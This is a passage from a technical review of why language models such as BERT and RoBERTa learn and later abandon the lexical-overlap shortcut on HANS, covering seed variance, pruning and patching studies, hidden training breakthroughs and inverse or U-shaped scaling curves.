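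Further training might move a run from one region to the other. Juneja and colleagues tested this on BERT models trained to recognise duplicate Quora questions. Poorly generalising models near the boundary sometimes drifted toward the larger cluster, but those deep inside the small one settled more firmly there, so on that task a region can trap a run. The cluster a model ended up in made little difference, however, since the two clusters' average scores on the paraphrase test PAWS differed by only about one point (43.6 and 42.4).

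Two further experiments suggest that the late rise on HANS does not depend on these clusters. When the team trained the classifier alone before fine-tuning all of BERT, the clusters largely disappeared, but HANS accuracy changed only slightly. RoBERTa models, which do much better on HANS, showed no clear clusters.

### Do larger models just succeed more often?

At least some individual runs switch during training. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* reports that RoBERTa-base's median accuracy across six runs on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs rose from 9.7% after one epoch to 76.8% after six epochs. The median of six runs is the average of the third and fourth scores, so at least four runs must have scored below 20% after one epoch, and at least four above 53% after six epochs. If both medians come from the same six runs, at least two of those runs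 rose from below 20% to above 53%.

A jump between two saved versions of one model is weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues saved BERT every 500 updates and found that its HANS accuracy fluctuated heavily throughout training while its MNLI accuracy stayed smooth.

The same study allows a direct test of the mixture account for model size. Zhou and colleagues trained each model with ten seeds on MNLI and SNLI together and reported the mean and standard deviation of accuracy on all of HANS.

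| Model | Base size | Large size |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 62.3% ± 1.5 | 72.4% ± 1.8 |
| RoBERTa | 72.5% ± 1.0 | 75.9% ± 1.0 |
| XLNet | 66.3% ± 1.1 | 75.8% ± 1.2 |

BERT-large's advantage over BERT-base must come mostly from a shift of the whole distribution of runs. BERT-base averaged 62.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If that average came from a mixture of runs at 50%, the score of a model that uses only the shortcut, and runs at BERT-large's average, the standard deviation would be about 11 points.

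The overall score could still hide a split within one category. The non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so a spread of 12 points there adds only about 2 points to the total's spread. Diender (2023) reports separate scores for each category in a thesis that compares 30 runs of RoBERTa-base with the 100 BERT-base runs, using the same training settings.

On the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, most RoBERTa runs scored well above 50%, though they varied considerably. The BERT runs ranged from near zero to just above 50%. If 3% of BERT-base runs reached the level of a typical RoBERTa run, a sample of 100 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. RoBERTa's advantage evidently doesn't come from succeeding more often at something BERT-base occasionally manages. On the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs, average accuracy was around 10% for BERT and 25%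 for RoBERTa. The two models are about the same size, so the comparison concerns pretraining rather than scale.

The mixture account better fits the results from few-shot prompting, where the largest OPT model did well on HANS in 4 of 10 runs. Those runs differ in which solved examples the prompt contains, so the chance variation comes from the examples and not from training.

Studies also still often use few seeds. Diender points out that Bhargava and colleagues, who used as few as three runs per model for their size curve, did not examine how much results varied between seeds. Ravuru and Srivastava used three seeds in 2026. Their best method for BERT-base scored 65.0% on HANS (standard deviation 4.4 points) and the next best scored 63.8% (standard deviation 4.1 points), so the order of the two could easily be due to chance.

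Three runs are enough to detect a gap as large as the 18 points between BERT-base and BERT-large with the standard training code, if the runs vary as little as those of Zhou and colleagues, but too few to show how accuracy is distributed across runs. The studies with ten or more fine-tuning runs per BERT model don't test models smaller than BERT-base, so they don't show whether a few runs of BERT-medium or BERT-small already do better than the flat average suggests.

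## What changes inside a model that stops using the shortcut?

The one BERT model whose internals researchers have analyzed on HANS kept the parts that match repeated words and added others that depend on them, rather than replacing the shortcut. Experiments on other tasks show that internal changes of this general kind can be abrupt, but not that a model must reach a particular size before they can happen.

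### Why look inside at all?

If the late rise were purely a scoring effect, models before and after it would compute their answers the same way, and only the margins would have shifted across zero. If models had gained an ability, part of the computation should be new. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a model separates the pairs, but it doesn't show which computation the model uses to do so.

Internal and visible changes don't have to happen together, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, gives the example of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but handles new examples only much later. While test accuracy stays flat, a mechanism that works on new examples gradually grows, and accuracy jumps once that mechanism outweighs the memorised answers. A sudden rise in accuracy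 is therefore weak evidence of a sudden internal change, and a gradual internal change can still produce a new ability.

### Pruning a fine-tuned BERT

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI for five epochs. Its MNLI accuracy levelled off early, and its HANS accuracy started to rise much later. The finished model scored 83.3% on MNLI and 86.7% on non-entailed pairs that swap subject and object. This run was unusually good, since none of the 100 BERT-base models trained by McCoy and colleagues exceeded 66% on those pairs. Bhaskar and colleagues mainly analysed the four non-entailed templates where their model did best, and accuracy never rose on some of the others.

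BERT-base has 144 attention heads. For each word, a head collects a weighted mix of information from the words in the input, and the weights are called its attention pattern. The network also has MLP layers, which process each word separately.

To find smaller working networks inside the model, the team gave every head and every MLP layer a switch. A head that is switched off outputs its average value over the training data, whatever the sentence. The team froze the model's weights and trained only the switches, to keep the predictions close to the full model's while turning off a set share of the components. They did this with 12 seeds for each share. No run turned off an MLP layer.

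With half of the components turned off, all 12 subnetworks stayed within about three points of the full model on MNLI, but their HANS scores differed greatly. One scored 41.4% on pairs with swapped subjects and objects, and 18.0% on pairs with a clause after "if". Another scored 19.5% on the swapped pairs and 50.2% on the "if" pairs, above the full model's 33.0% on the latter. With 70% of the components turned off, the subnetworks still scored 74 to 76% on MNLI, but almost all of them followed the shortcut on almost every template.

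Between these levels, HANS accuracy fell fairly smoothly as more components were switched off, which is hard to reconcile with a single "syntax" component that either works or doesn't. The half-size networks also had different strengths, which suggests that different heads help with different sentence structures.

### Replacement or addition?

One explanation for grokking is that a network contains competing subnetworks and eventually switches from one to another. Something similar could be true of BERT, since Juneja and colleagues found that shortcut-following and better-generalising models tend to lie in separate regions of the loss surface. Bhaskar and colleagues tested two predictions of this idea: the subnetworks that generalise should share few parts with those that don't, and the model should need less of its network when it switches.

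Neither prediction held. Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork at both levels of pruning, including the subnetworks that followed the shortcut throughout. If pruning had kept heads at random, the 12 smallest subnetworks would have had fewer than 0.0001 heads in common on average. Four of the nine heads link words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis. Others attend to the previous or next word, or to the marker that separates the sentences. All nine also appeared in subnetworks taken from the checkpoint just before HANS accuracy began to rise.

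To test the second prediction, the team measured effective size, the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy is within three points of the full model's. During training, effective size stayed roughly flat on MNLI but rose steeply on HANS as accuracy improved. Part of this increase comes from the definition, because while the full model scores near 0% on non-entailed pairs, any small network that follows the shortcut will match it. Even so, effective size would have stayed small if BERT had switched to a compact new method.

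The team then switched off heads in the full model. Removing some of the nine heads lowered accuracy on the non-entailed pairs, whereas it should have raised accuracy if the heads only carried the shortcut.

| Heads switched off | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Prepositional phrase | Clause after "if" | Clause after a verb such as "believed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
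| One head outside the nine (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Head 0 in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
| That head and two others of the nine | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 4.7% |
| Head 10 in layer 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 72.2% | 41.1% | 38.7% |

The model evidently needs some of these heads to classify the non-entailed pairs correctly. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that it first learns a "heuristic core" of simple features and then generalises by adding heads that build on them. This makes sense for a pair such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", because a model has to find both people in each sentence before it can detect that they have changed roles.

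So the evidence favours an addition to the shortcut's machinery, with some reservations. The table covers only non-entailed pairs, so part of each drop could come from a stronger bias towards answering "entailment". The nine heads also don't all have the same effect, since removing one in a late layer helped on both kinds of clause (last row). Finally, the experiment shows that subnetworks without enough of the added heads fail, but not what those heads compute.

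Other shortcuts can be easier to remove. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after planting one actor's name in some positive reviews and another's in some negative ones. A few attention heads in late layers responded to the names and pushed the model towards a label. When a planted name pointed to the wrong label, accuracy fell by about 30 points. Switching off those heads reduced the drop to 6 points and barely changed accuracy on reviews with their original names. An actor's name is of little use for judging a review, but finding repeated words is a sensible first step in comparing two sentences.

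### Other models, and a direct intervention

RoBERTa-base gave similar results. Its subnetworks shared 11 heads, and its effective size on HANS also rose with accuracy. Switching off the most important shared head lowered accuracy on the prepositional-phrase pairs from 93.2% to 73.9%, a smaller loss than in BERT. The subnetworks with half their components switched off still scored at least 42% on each of the four templates, so RoBERTa seems to have more heads that can do this work.

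GPT-2 is a less convincing case. Even after ten epochs, it exceeded 30% accuracy on only one non-entailed template, the one with clauses after "if". When Bhaskar and colleagues pruned the model more heavily, its average accuracy on that template rose from 26.9% to 33.9%, but its accuracy on two entailed templates fell by about 12 points each. Simply predicting "non-entailment" more often would produce much the same changes. They suggest that GPT-2 may have learned crude rules for contradiction as well as for entailment.

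*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on heads in a newer model, Gemma 3 1B. These heads help process sentences like "the banker who the tourists saw", where "who" stands for the missing object of "saw". Multiplying their activity by 1.5 raised HANS accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%, and multiplying it by 0.8 lowered accuracy to 51.6%. The heads seem to influence the answers, but the model remained close to chance.

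### Putting later attention patterns into an earlier model

Pruning shows which parts a model relies on, but gives only a rough idea of how quickly they formed. Baherwani and colleagues studied the moment of change, on simpler tasks than HANS. They used Pythia, a family of text-generating models with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They studied models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size.

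In one task, the prompt contains a string and then repeats it without its last token, and the model has to supply that token. All ten models learned this at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller ones never did. Three other tasks were to complete a repeated word, continue a numbered pattern and work out who receives something in a sentence about two people.

In Baherwani and colleagues' training curves, the probability of the correct token stays very low and then jumps between two neighbouring checkpoints, which are mostly 1,000 updates apart, or about 0.7% of a full training run. The team presents this as evidence against the metric objection, because probability is a continuous metric. This evidence is only partly convincing, because probability has an S-shaped relationship to the model's internal scores. If the log-odds of the correct token rise in equal steps from −8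 to −4, 0 and 4, its probability rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 50% and 98%.

The stronger evidence comes from patching, which means copying part of one model's internal activity into another while it runs. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Find the first checkpoint at which the correct token is the model's top choice, and take the checkpoint just before it as well.
2. Run the later checkpoint on the prompt and record one head's attention pattern *S*′, a table of how strongly each token draws on each earlier token.
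3. Run the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt. At that head, replace its own pattern *S* with *S*′, but keep its own values *V*, the information the head collects from each token. The head now outputs *S*′*V* instead of *SV*.
4. Let the earlier checkpoint finish the calculation with its own weights, and note how much the probability of the correct token changes.
5. Repeat this for every head, leaving out those that merely shift more attention to the first token. Rank the rest by their effect, then patch the top heads together, up to 16 at a time.

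Patching these heads at the same time closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. The earlier model could therefore already do much of the remaining calculation, and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. Before the jump, two of the important heads in the copying task spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one focused on the previous token and the other on the token to be copied.

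The team chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt it used to test them, which makes a large result more likely. The change also looks more sudden on a single prompt than it would across a whole task, because the jump came at different times for different prompts of the same kind. In the 410-million-parameter models, the top heads for two copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

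Another experiment supports the idea that the slow part of learning is finding the right pattern. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task in which each output bit depends on 3 of 16 input bits. Normally the loss stayed flat for long periods and fell in jumps. When they biased attention towards the correct bits from the start, the models learned smoothly and almost at once. Giving the models more heads also helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find a useful pattern. This might help explain why larger models succeed earlier, and it would fit the added heads in BERT. However, nobody has reported this patching test on HANS.

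### Jumps beneath a smooth loss curve

A model could also go through many sudden changes at different times without any of them showing in its overall loss.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for finding such changes. Each stretch of training moves the model's weights by some amount Δθ, and this movement can be split into separate directions *b*. To a first approximation, the change in loss on a single token *x* is then

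Δ*L*(*x*) ≈ Σ (*b* · ∇*L*(*x*)) · (*b* · Δθ),

where the sum runs over the directions and ∇*L*(*x*) describes how the loss on that token responds to each weight. The full method adds a correction for curvature. It then groups tokens whose loss changes at similar times along the same direction.

In a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but did not isolate the skill of carrying a one. In the best such group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% with the new method. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the new method's groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause.

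Kangaslahti and colleagues report that 35.5% of the groups in the arithmetic model had a hidden breakthrough after overall loss had levelled off. But their measure locates the point where a curve accelerates most, and every curve, even one that bends gently, has such a point. The count therefore shows that learning continued during the plateau, while the evidence that it was sudden comes from the shapes of individual curves.

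Barez and colleagues, citing Du and colleagues among their evidence, reject the idea that scoring explains every reported jump, because some continuous metrics and internal measurements change sharply too. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes of mechanism. In experiments they describe, many attention heads developed gradually but together produced a sharp transition. They add that nearly all the evidence that internal changes come before changes in behaviour is retrospective, because researchers usually study a finished mechanism and then look for it in earlier checkpoints.

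### From training time to model size

No study found so far traces how the internal change on HANS varies with model size. Bhaskar and colleagues pruned three models, all with roughly 120 million parameters, and warn that models with 7 billion or more may generalise differently. Smaller models must differ at least in detail. BERT-tiny has only four attention heads in total, so it cannot contain a core of nine, although fewer heads might do the same job less well.

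*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest study of internal mechanisms across both training and model size, though it uses tasks other than HANS. It followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of pretraining. Its four tasks included subject-verb agreement and choosing a plausible end year for a war. The important kinds of attention head appeared after similar amounts of text in models of very different sizes, at about the time performance improved. All but the weakest model reached about the same final performance.

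Tigges and colleagues show that a mechanism can form within a short stretch of training, even in a small model. They chose tasks that small models can learn, so their results don't rule out a size threshold for harder ones. The copying results of Baherwani and colleagues are also evidence against a fixed threshold, because at the smaller sizes some seeds succeeded and others failed. Testing whether HANS is different would require pruning and patching BERT models of several sizes throughout fine-tuning.

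## Why do some tasks get worse with scale and then recover?

On some tests, accuracy falls as language models grow and rises again in still larger ones. The leading explanation is that such a test contains an easier task that gives the wrong answer to the real one. Models learn the easier task first, and their scores drop until they can do the real one as well. Experiments on questions containing "not" support this account fairly well, but for most other tasks it remains a hypothesis. Two skills that both improve steadily can combine to produce this curve, so it doesn't require any ability to appear suddenly.

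### A contest for tasks that get worse

The best-known cases come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran to collect them. Entrants submitted at least 300 examples of a task and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. The organisers also tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one model family. They received 99 entries over two rounds and gave third prizes to 11. No entry won a second or grand prize, largely because none showed convincingly that the failure would matter in real use.

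| Task | What the model has to do | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence, including its mistake | Strong prior |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with an unusual word | Strong prior |
| Redefine | Use a new definition, such as π = 462 | Strong prior |
| Prompt Injection | Copy text that contains a command, without obeying it | Strong prior |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument that people often get wrong | Unwanted imitation |
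| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Distractor task |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, when the wrong option rounds to decimal places | Distractor task |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern of symbols | Distractor task |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that adds to a story, when the other option repeats it | Distractor task |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, after examples in which every good bet won | Misleading examples |
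| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation, when the last solved example has a different answer | Misleading examples |

A strong prior means that familiar text from pretraining outweighs the instructions in the prompt. Unwanted imitation means that models reproduce human errors in their training data. McKenzie and colleagues proposed these causes after studying the tasks and the curves, but did not test them by experiment. They also checked the answer keys, since a test with its answers reversed would show inverse scaling too. People agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of the sampled examples in every winning task.

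For ten of the eleven tasks, the contest measured performance by loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct option relative to the other options. The eleventh, Prompt Injection, used the loss on a fixed piece of text. Loss has no cut-off between right and wrong, so a steady worsening in loss can't come from one.

Loss can also mislead because it rises when a model that is only guessing becomes more confident. The published curves for the same ten tasks show accuracy, which doesn't have this problem. On several tasks the larger models score well below chance, which overconfident guessing would not produce.

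Modus Tollens is a weaker case. Its correct answer is always "Yes", and accuracy in most model families drops from nearly 100% to nearly 0% as the models grow. A change in how readily models answer "Yes" would be enough to cause this drop.

### An easier question inside the real one

NeQA provides the clearest example of a distractor task. One question asks what a beagle is not a type of, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". The real task is to answer the question as written, and the distractor task is to answer it without the "not". McKenzie and colleagues describe how performance could change with scale:

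1. Small models can't handle the multiple-choice format. They guess and score about 50%.
2. Larger models handle the format and connect beagles with dogs, but ignore the "not". They choose "dog", and their accuracy falls below 50%.
3. Still larger models take the "not" into account and choose "pigeon", so accuracy rises again.

The first two stages match the results on NeQA. In many model families, accuracy was near chance in small models and fell below chance beyond roughly 10²² training operations. The third stage was a prediction for larger models.

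This account implies that medium-sized models give the distractor's answer, not just any wrong answer. Accuracy on NeQA can't confirm this on its own, because each question has only two options and the wrong one is always the distractor's answer.

Performance on some tasks also got worse during training. McKenzie and colleagues tested Anthropic's models at 15 points during their training runs. Performance on NeQA, Hindsight Neglect and Pattern Match Suppression declined with more training at every model size. On Resisting Correction, most models got worse and then recovered within a single run, and for the largest model the trend reversed again near the end.

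### How far larger models recovered

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei and colleagues ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, using the contest's prompts and scoring.

| Tasks | PaLM results as size increases |
|---|---|
| Sig Figs, Hindsight Neglect | Fall, then a strong recovery |
| NeQA, Memo Trap, Resisting Correction, Modus Tollens | Fall, then a partial recovery that ends below the smallest model |
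| Redefine, Pattern Match Suppression, Into the Unknown, Prompt Injection | Fall without recovery |
| Repetitive Algebra | Steady rise |

Wei and colleagues classify the six tasks in the first two rows as U-shaped. They acknowledge that this doesn't mean models had solved the tasks, since even the best scores were often close to chance. McKenzie and colleagues describe the upturns on NeQA and Memo Trap as slight. With only four model sizes, small fluctuations can look like a U-shape. If four different scores came in random order, they would fall and then rise a quarter of the time.

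Wei and colleagues suggest that each of the eleven tasks contains a distractor, but they call this a "speculative hypothesis" and did not test it. They also explain that measuring the distractor task separately would be an imperfect test, because skill at the distractor can help with the real task as well as interfere with it. On NeQA, for example, a model has to know that a beagle is a dog before it can rule that option out.

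Later results from GPT-4 show how much these labels depend on the largest model available. GPT-4 did well on Into the Unknown, where PaLM had only got worse. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell across three GPT-3 models and GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% for GPT-4. But GPT-4 scored below chance on Memo Trap. McKenzie and colleagues are unsure whether GPT-4 belongs on the same curve as its predecessors. All these models are several generations behind those of late 2026.

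### Changing the prompt changes the curve

Wei and colleagues also tried adding one solved example to each prompt. PaLM had only got worse with scale on four tasks. With the example, three of them became U-shaped and the fourth, Redefine, became flat. The largest model improved on all four, but it still did worse than the smallest model, or not much better, on six of the ten tasks that were U-shaped or flat with one example.

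Next, they gave the models an example whose answer included written reasoning and had them reason step by step too. Performance then rose with model size on NeQA, Into the Unknown, Pattern Match Suppression and Redefine. On Modus Tollens, every model scored close to 100%. The curve on Redefine rose mainly because smaller models did worse than with a plain example, while the largest model gained only about six points.

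These examples were tailored to each task and included an explanation of how to avoid the trap. In the one for Into the Unknown, for instance, the explanation is that a fact already stated in the story doesn't help. The improvements suggest that models can do some of these tasks once the prompt makes clear what to do, so a low score without examples does not prove that a model lacks the ability.

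More examples in the prompt don't always help, however. With up to 72, McKenzie and colleagues found better trends on most tasks, but on Sig Figs the examples seemed to harm every model they tested this way.

### Taking the negation task apart

In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) tested the distractor account more directly by measuring two skills separately. They asked models the original questions, without the negation, and then asked whether pairs such as "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love" are the same or different. In two series of GPT-3 models, accuracy on the original questions improved roughly linearly with scale. Accuracy on the sentence pairs followed an S-curve, staying low at first and then rising steeply.

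Let *q* be the chance that a model answers the original question correctly, and *n* the chance that it takes the negation into account. A model that ignores the negation gives its answer to the original question, which is correct for the negated one only if it was wrong for the original. A model that notices the negation switches to the other option, and is right if it knew the original answer. If the two skills are independent,

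accuracy = *n*·*q* + (1 − *n*)·(1 − *q*).

Zhang and colleagues calculate *n* as (*t* − 0.5)/0.5, where *t* is the accuracy on the sentence pairs, so guessing gives *n* = 0. The values of *q* and *n* below are invented.

| Model | Original question (*q*) | Negation (*n*) | Accuracy on the negated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.05 | 32% |
| Large | 0.90 | 0.30 | 34% |
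| Largest | 0.95 | 0.95 | 91% |

Neither skill gets worse as the models get larger, but the medium model scores 18 points lower than the small one despite having more knowledge. The large model is much better than the medium one at both skills but scores only two points higher, because its better knowledge mostly makes it more consistently wrong.

Rearranging the formula makes the reason easier to see:

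accuracy = ½ + ½·(2*q* − 1)·(2*n* − 1).

Better knowledge of the original answers lowers accuracy when *n* is below one half, because the last factor is then negative, and raises it when *n* is above one half. Accuracy returns to 50% exactly when *n* reaches one half, however good the model is at the original questions.

A U-shape therefore doesn't require an S-curve. Suppose *q* and *n* both rise in a straight line, *q* from 0.5 to 1 and *n* from 0 to 1. Accuracy first falls from 50% to about 44%, returns to 50% halfway along, and ends at 100%. The S-curve makes the dip deeper and the recovery steeper because negation lags further behind. The S-curve may also be partly a metric artifact, since Zhang and colleagues measured understanding of negation by accuracy on a question with two options.

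The turning point also moved in their results. Performance fell with size in three of the four model families they tested when the prompt was a plain question, but rose in all four when the prompt added solved examples and step-by-step reasoning. As the prompts became more informative, GPT-3's curve went from falling to U-shaped to rising. Zhang and colleagues interpret these curves as parts of one U-shape, with stronger prompts or better training moving the turning point to smaller models. In one case, telling models that negated sentences differ from the originals made the S-curve start rising much earlier, though that hint nearly gives away the answer.

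In another experiment, they changed the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on film reviews followed by a sentence such as "This does suggest it is good", and in a small share of cases that sentence contained "does not". After one pass through the data, performance on negated sentences depended on how common negation had been:

| Share of negated training examples | Performance as model size increases |
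|---|---|
| 0.01% | Falls |
| 0.1% | Falls, then rises |
| 1% | Rises |

With three training passes instead of one, the curve for 0.01% also became U-shaped. The point where a curve turns therefore depends on the training examples, the length of training and model size. Recovery comes later when counterexamples are rare, which may matter for MNLI, where few pairs contradict the overlap shortcut.

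For the experiments on large models, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset of 1,718 negated questions but used only 100 of them for the scaling curves. They drew these from a subset on which models clearly improved at the original, unnegated versions, so selection partly explains the steady rise in *q*. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points. Zhang and colleagues say their formula is meant to explain the direction of a curve, not to predict exact scores.

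### Opposite curves that cancel out

A flat average can also conceal falls and recoveries. Wu and Lo looked for them in 56 models on six multiple-choice tests where accuracy stays flat and then rises. They scored each answer as

−(1 − *p*)²,

where *p* is again the probability of the correct option relative to the others, so a perfect score is 0. They picked the point where overall accuracy takes off by eye, and ranked the questions by how well models below that point did on them. For MMLU, they divided the 14,042 questions into ten groups of increasing difficulty.

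As training compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then recovered, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and then rose steadily. In this invented example, half the questions are easy and half are hard.

| Size | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| 2 | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| 3 | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 57% | 66% |
| 5 | 92% | 80% | 86% |

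Average performance starts to rise once performance on the easy questions stops falling. Wu and Lo found that these two turning points also roughly coincide in their data.

They attribute the U-shape on hard questions to distractor tasks. For easy questions, they point to double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises as the network overfits, and falls again in larger networks. They did not test either explanation.

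One of their examples only partly fits the distractor account. An MMLU question asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 0.18. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", the answer one would choose by overlooking "doesn't". But they also gave 0.29 to "cold to hot ever", which overlooking "doesn't" would not explain.

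The sorting method may exaggerate the pattern. Wu and Lo label a question hard if models below the take-off did badly on it, then use the same models to draw the curve up to that point. Some questions will be labelled hard only because these models happened to do badly on them, and scores on those should improve in other models. Also, when the overall average is flat, if some groups fall, others must rise. Sorting the questions with one set of models and drawing the curves with another would be a fairer test. The same procedure did not produce opposite curves on three tests where performance improves steadily, which suggests that sorting is not the only cause.

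Changes in confidence could explain much of the rest. Wu and Lo show the answers of three Pythia models to twelve MMLU questions. The models were trained on the same text and have 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters. On a question about what people make from cacao seeds, the probability of "chocolate" is 0.37 for the smallest model, 0.71 for the middle one and 0.32 for the largest. On a question about impact craters, the probabilities of the correct option are 0.17, 0.02 and 0.14. Across all twelve questions, the middle model gives its most likely option a probability between 0.43 and 0.82, while the largest gives no option more than 0.37.

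The middle model may be guessing confidently, sometimes correctly and sometimes not, while the largest may be spreading its probability more evenly across the answers. That would lower the scores on easy questions and raise them on hard ones, even if the largest model knew no more than the middle one. Wu and Lo's score is a variant of the Brier score, which can also improve in models that are still guessing.

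The pattern also depends on the choice of score. When Wu and Lo used accuracy instead, the inverted U on easy questions remained, but the hard questions no longer showed a clear recovery. Accuracy on the hardest group fell close to zero and stayed there.

Wu and Lo then tried to forecast the rise from models below the take-off. They fitted a parabola to the hard questions and a more flexible curve to the easy ones, averaged the two, and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU this predicted the rise, while a standard S-curve fitted to overall accuracy missed it. This is evidence that such rises are not wholly unpredictable, but a parabola fitted to a fall that is levelling off must eventually turn upwards, so the rise is partly built into the method. When Wu and Lo replaced the parabola with higher-degree curves, the forecasts were poor.

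### Newer models that seem to get worse

A larger model can also score lower because it lacks a skill that the test requires but isn't meant to measure. In *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026) tested models that read both images and text. UML diagrams use arrows to show how the parts of a program, called classes, are related. In some test diagrams, the arrow contradicted what the class names suggest, for example by making Animal a kind of Dog. The table gives accuracy on those diagrams.

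| Model family | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 39% | 2% | 15% | 19% (38 billion) |
| Qwen3 | 22% | 32% | 76% | 80% (32 billion) |

InternVL3.5 seems to show inverse scaling, apparently because larger models rely more on the names and less on the arrows. To check this, Cheng and colleagues replaced the names with initials, which removed any expectations the names created. The 4-billion-parameter model then got only 12% right and the 8-billion model 49%, so neither could read the arrows reliably. The 2-billion model also failed this check and had trouble reading the class names, so its higher score with the original names is not a sign of greater skill.

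The largest InternVL3.5 model passed both checks but got only 19% right when the names were misleading. It could read arrows, but usually followed the names when the two conflicted. In the formula for negated questions, a low *n* could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that it has the skill but doesn't use it. Only a separate test, like the one with initials, can distinguish the two.

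Larger Qwen3 models did better on these two-class diagrams, but not when Cheng and colleagues added a third class and reversed all the arrows. The largest model then scored 32%, while the smallest scored 35%. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, scored 91% on the two-class diagrams and 86% on the three-class ones.

Inverse scaling also appears in ordinary benchmarks, though usually over short stretches of the scaling curve. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared 19 vision-language models from four families on eight benchmarks. Within each category of question, they counted the comparisons in which the smaller of two models got at least five more questions right, and found 375 out of 10,434 (3.6%). In the three families with more than two models, the smallest model beat the largest by that margin in only 9 of 666 comparisons. In the fourth family, Molmo 2, which has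 only two models, the smaller model did so in 20 of 222.

Some of the gaps are large. On a jigsaw task, Qwen3-VL scored 84% with 4 billion parameters and 60% with 30 billion. The 30-billion model uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, but a 32-billion model that uses all of its parameters still scored 22 points below the 4-billion one.

Of the affected curves, 87% went both up and down as model size increased, some in U-shapes and others in much less regular patterns. On one engineering category, the eight InternVL3.5 models scored 28%, 48%, 45%, 31%, 52%, 59%, 62% and 28%. These scores are consistent with a test of just 29 questions, so some of the movement is probably due to chance. Saxena and colleagues also note that models within a family can differ in training data and in the component that processes images. They suggest possible causes, including distractors, but do not establish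 any.

Saxena and colleagues had selected 375 cases in which the smaller model came out ahead. When they told the models to reason step by step, 96 of these cases remained and 101 reversed. Reasoning did not necessarily help the larger models in all the other cases, because the smaller model lost accuracy in 251 of the 375, and the larger models recovered fewer than half of the questions they had previously lost. The smaller model's advantage would also probably have shrunk somewhat under any new prompt, because the cases were selected for that advantage.

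*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) has the same problem. In tests of 31 models, small ones beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 problems. On those 115, asking seven models for brief answers reduced the small models' lead from 44 to 15 points. Long answers may well have caused some of the large models' errors, but a fair estimate of the effect requires problems chosen without regard to which models solved them.

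## Is the rise on HANS the second half of a U-shaped curve?

The rise is probably the second half of a U-shaped curve when accuracy is plotted against the amount of training data. RoBERTa-large does worse on HANS after fine-tuning on about 1,500 MNLI pairs than it did before fine-tuning, but after training on all of MNLI it does much better than at either stage. The evidence for a U-shaped curve as model size increases is weaker. The fine-tuned BERT models show no clear fall before the rise, because even the smallest already follows the overlap shortcut. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs falls with size in some prompted models, but no series of model sizes shows a fall followed by a real recovery.

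### One process, two curves

On HANS, the true task is to judge entailment, and the distractor task is to check whether the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. The two tasks give the same answer on the entailed half of the examples and opposite answers on the non-entailed half.

Suppose a model guesses evenly among the three MNLI labels on a share *g* of the pairs, follows the shortcut on a share *s*, and judges entailment correctly on the remaining share *c*. Then

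entailed accuracy = *g*/3 + *s* + *c*

non-entailed accuracy = 2*g*/3 + *c*

average = ½ + *c*/2.

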